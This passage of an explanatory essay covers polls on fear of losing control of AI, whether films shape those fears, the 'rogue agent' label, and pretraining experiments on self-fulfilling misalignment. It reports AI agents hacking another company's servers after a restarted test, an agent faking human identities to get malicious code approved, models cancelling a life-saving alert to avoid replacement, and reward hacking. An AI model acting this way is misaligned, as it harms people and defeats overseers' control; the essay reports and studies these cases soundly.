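| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| can optimise itself | +58 | +45 |

The public thought loss of control more likely than not, while the experts leaned the other way. Neither group expected AI to destroy humanity, but the experts rejected the idea much more firmly. The public also rated loss of control as more likely than machine consciousness, so on average they don't seem to think a machine has to become conscious before people lose control of it. That view is closer to the experts' account of how control would be lost than to the Skynet story.

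Only about 25 experts judged each statement, because each person rated just 15 of the 71, and most of the experts worked in Germany. Brauner and colleagues found that the public's answers varied less from topic to topic. If people who aren't sure tend to choose an answer near the middle, that would raise the public's score for very unlikely events and could partly explain the gap on human extinction. Both groups answered before the incidents of 2026, so either might answer differently now.

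American polls from 2026 are more recent but less detailed. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June, before the Hugging Face attack, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that worry about job losses also grew.

Pollsters asked more directly about control after the attack. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. An October AP-NORC survey, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many want it to protect workers.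 The questions differed from Pew's, so the results can't show how much the attack changed people's views.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order. This ranking is sensible on present evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the public is preoccupied with killer robots.

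People's answers can depend on what a pollster suggests to them. Pew Research Center avoided this problem in part of its survey for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) by asking 5,023 adults to describe AI's risks in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings with Wiblin. In his summary of the interview, the main fears are that AI will degrade basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. Losing abilities is much closer to passive loss of control than to anything in *The Terminator*.

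None of these questions was about where a loss of control would begin. Someone who wants AI kept under human control might be thinking of a bug, a hostile machine or a careless company. The CBS comparison comes closest, since it separates what AI does on its own from what people do with it, but it doesn't distinguish a programming mistake from behavior learned in training.

### Do films cause these fears?

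Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP that his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, because "people relate to that". He seems to use the film as a familiar comparison, not to have gotten his fear from it.

In 2022, Karim Nader and colleagues published a US study that combined focus groups with an online survey about AI in entertainment. People who thought that films and television portray AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as something that takes jobs or watches people. This correlation could have several explanations. Films may have taught people what to expect, people who already expected killer robots may find films about them more realistic, or people who know little about AI may be more likely both to trust the films and to expect robots.

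In the British survey, 14 of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, or about 2%, mentioned fiction. Two of them named *The Terminator*, while six named Steven Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, possibly because its title contains the term. A film can influence people who don't mention it, so a low count doesn't show that films have no effect. Cave and colleagues say the number is too small to support conclusions.

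Fear of AI may also come from sources other than films. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after the launch of ChatGPT. Another study they cite argues that experts' public statements make people more aware of existential risks. A third found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, which counts against the view that the public is afraid only because it is ignorant. By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which could also alarm the public.

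Old films alone also can't explain why concern about AI has grown recently. *The Terminator* was as easy to watch in 2021 as in 2026, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 points in between. Films might still affect how people understand the news, for example by making a report about a disobedient AI agent seem like the start of a familiar plot.

The clearest known case of a film changing what someone did about computers is President Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his top military officer whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, after people had examined the actual systems, the officer reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The government issued a directive on computer security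 the following year.

One president's example can't show whether films change beliefs more generally. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or something else, then question both groups afterwards. They would also have to question them again some months later, because any effect of a frightening film may fade.

### Do agents "go rogue"?

During 2026, news reports came to call agents that broke out of tests "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that the word unhelpfully describes a machine as if it were a person. He thinks it makes good clickbait and obscures many important issues. Petra Molnar makes a similar complaint about "responsibility laundering".

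A headline can be accurate and still leave out the human decision behind an incident. One possible headline, "Rogue AI agents hack Hugging Face", mentions only the machines as actors. An equally accurate one, "OpenAI restarts hacking test after server takeover, and its agents attack Hugging Face", includes the company's decision, so it gives readers a reason to ask who restarted the test and why.

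Someone can object to the word "rogue" and still think the behaviour is serious, and Moody isn't trying to play the incidents down. His article also covers an agent that invented several human identities during a British government test and used them to get malicious code approved, and he reports researchers' growing concern.

The word "rogue" does have a respectable use, though. In 1995, newspapers called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after his hidden losses of more than £800 million ruined Barings Bank. Few people concluded that the bank was blameless, because managers had let him make trades and also supervise the records of them, which made the losses easy to hide. "Rogue" meant that he had acted outside what his employer authorised. The label didn't settle who should have stopped him. In that sense, the July agents were rogue too. The comparison is weaker on motive, because Leeson knew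 that he was deceiving his employers, and it is much less clear what would correspond to that in an agent.

Dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film is also a mistake. A March commentary in Fortune complains that "science fiction" was for years the standard response to warnings about AI. Its example is a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Most people weren't too worried, because the chatbot couldn't do any of those things, but an agent with the right tools might be able to. Four months after the commentary appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

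The complaint is logically right, since a plot's popularity with screenwriters isn't evidence for or against it. The same commentary describes a "Terminator-style scenario" in the making and says that AI systems were willing to kill to survive in Anthropic's tests. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers invented a scenario in which an executive about to replace the model was trapped in a room with too little oxygen. Many models cancelled the alert that would have saved him. Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived. The result is worth knowing, but readers told only that AI will kill to survive won't know how artificial the test was.

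A reporter can avoid both mistakes by saying who gave the agent its task, what the agent did, and which limit failed to stop it. Reporters may still use "rogue" because it takes less space than that description.

### Can stories about AI make models behave worse?

Films and news reports may affect AI systems as well as human audiences. In pre-training, models learn from internet text that includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, articles about disobedient agents and research papers about deceptive AI. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI turning on its makers might learn to expect this behavior from AI assistants, and then behave that way itself when told it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

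Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The main experiment had four versions:

- The *unfiltered* model learned from ordinary web text.
- The *filtered* model learned from the same text after the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL. The filter caught about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training.
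- A third model got ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1% of its training text.
- A fourth got ordinary text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which AI systems face the same situations and behave well.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries, among other things. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

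| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With added bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| With added good examples | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, from 45% to 51%, in situations the documents covered, and not at all in others. Each question had two answers, so random guessing would pick the misaligned one half the time. Both rates are close to that, so the rise is weak evidence that bad examples gave a model any firm tendency to misbehave.

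The comparison between filtered and unfiltered text seems to be better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, though the filter removed ordinary articles about AI as well as frightening stories. The filtered model may have chosen differently because its training text included little about AI systems of any kind. The experiment also can't separate the effects of films, news and safety research.

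Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with conversations and examples of safe answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model initially trained on good examples. The model initially trained on bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one, possibly because a model that has already learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some other versions, where the researchers added them only near the end of the initial training, so timing may matter as much as content.

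Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability by only two to four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained even when the researchers didn't add the documents until late in training, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain a large model from scratch.

These were small models answering one multiple-choice question at a time. They couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks, so the results only cover which answers a model chooses. Each version took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. The researchers didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that seems to have taught OpenAI's agents their habits. In another test, good examples didn't stop narrow bad habits from spreading (emergent misalignment).

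Other experiments suggest that training a model on documents can change its behaviour, but not always in the way a developer wants. In early 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking but gave no examples of how to do it. Documents claiming that Claude often cheats made the models somewhat more likely to cheat, though standard further training removed the worst behaviour. Jose and Stastny's attempt to inoculate a model with documents, described earlier, backfired.

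For developers, the results with good examples are more useful than an argument for keeping science fiction out of training data. Filtering out every text about unfriendly machines would also remove warnings, research and a lot of ordinary knowledge about AI, and filtering reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good examples did. If hostile stories do turn out to affect larger models, the effect will come through training, where developers choose the text and can test the model before release.
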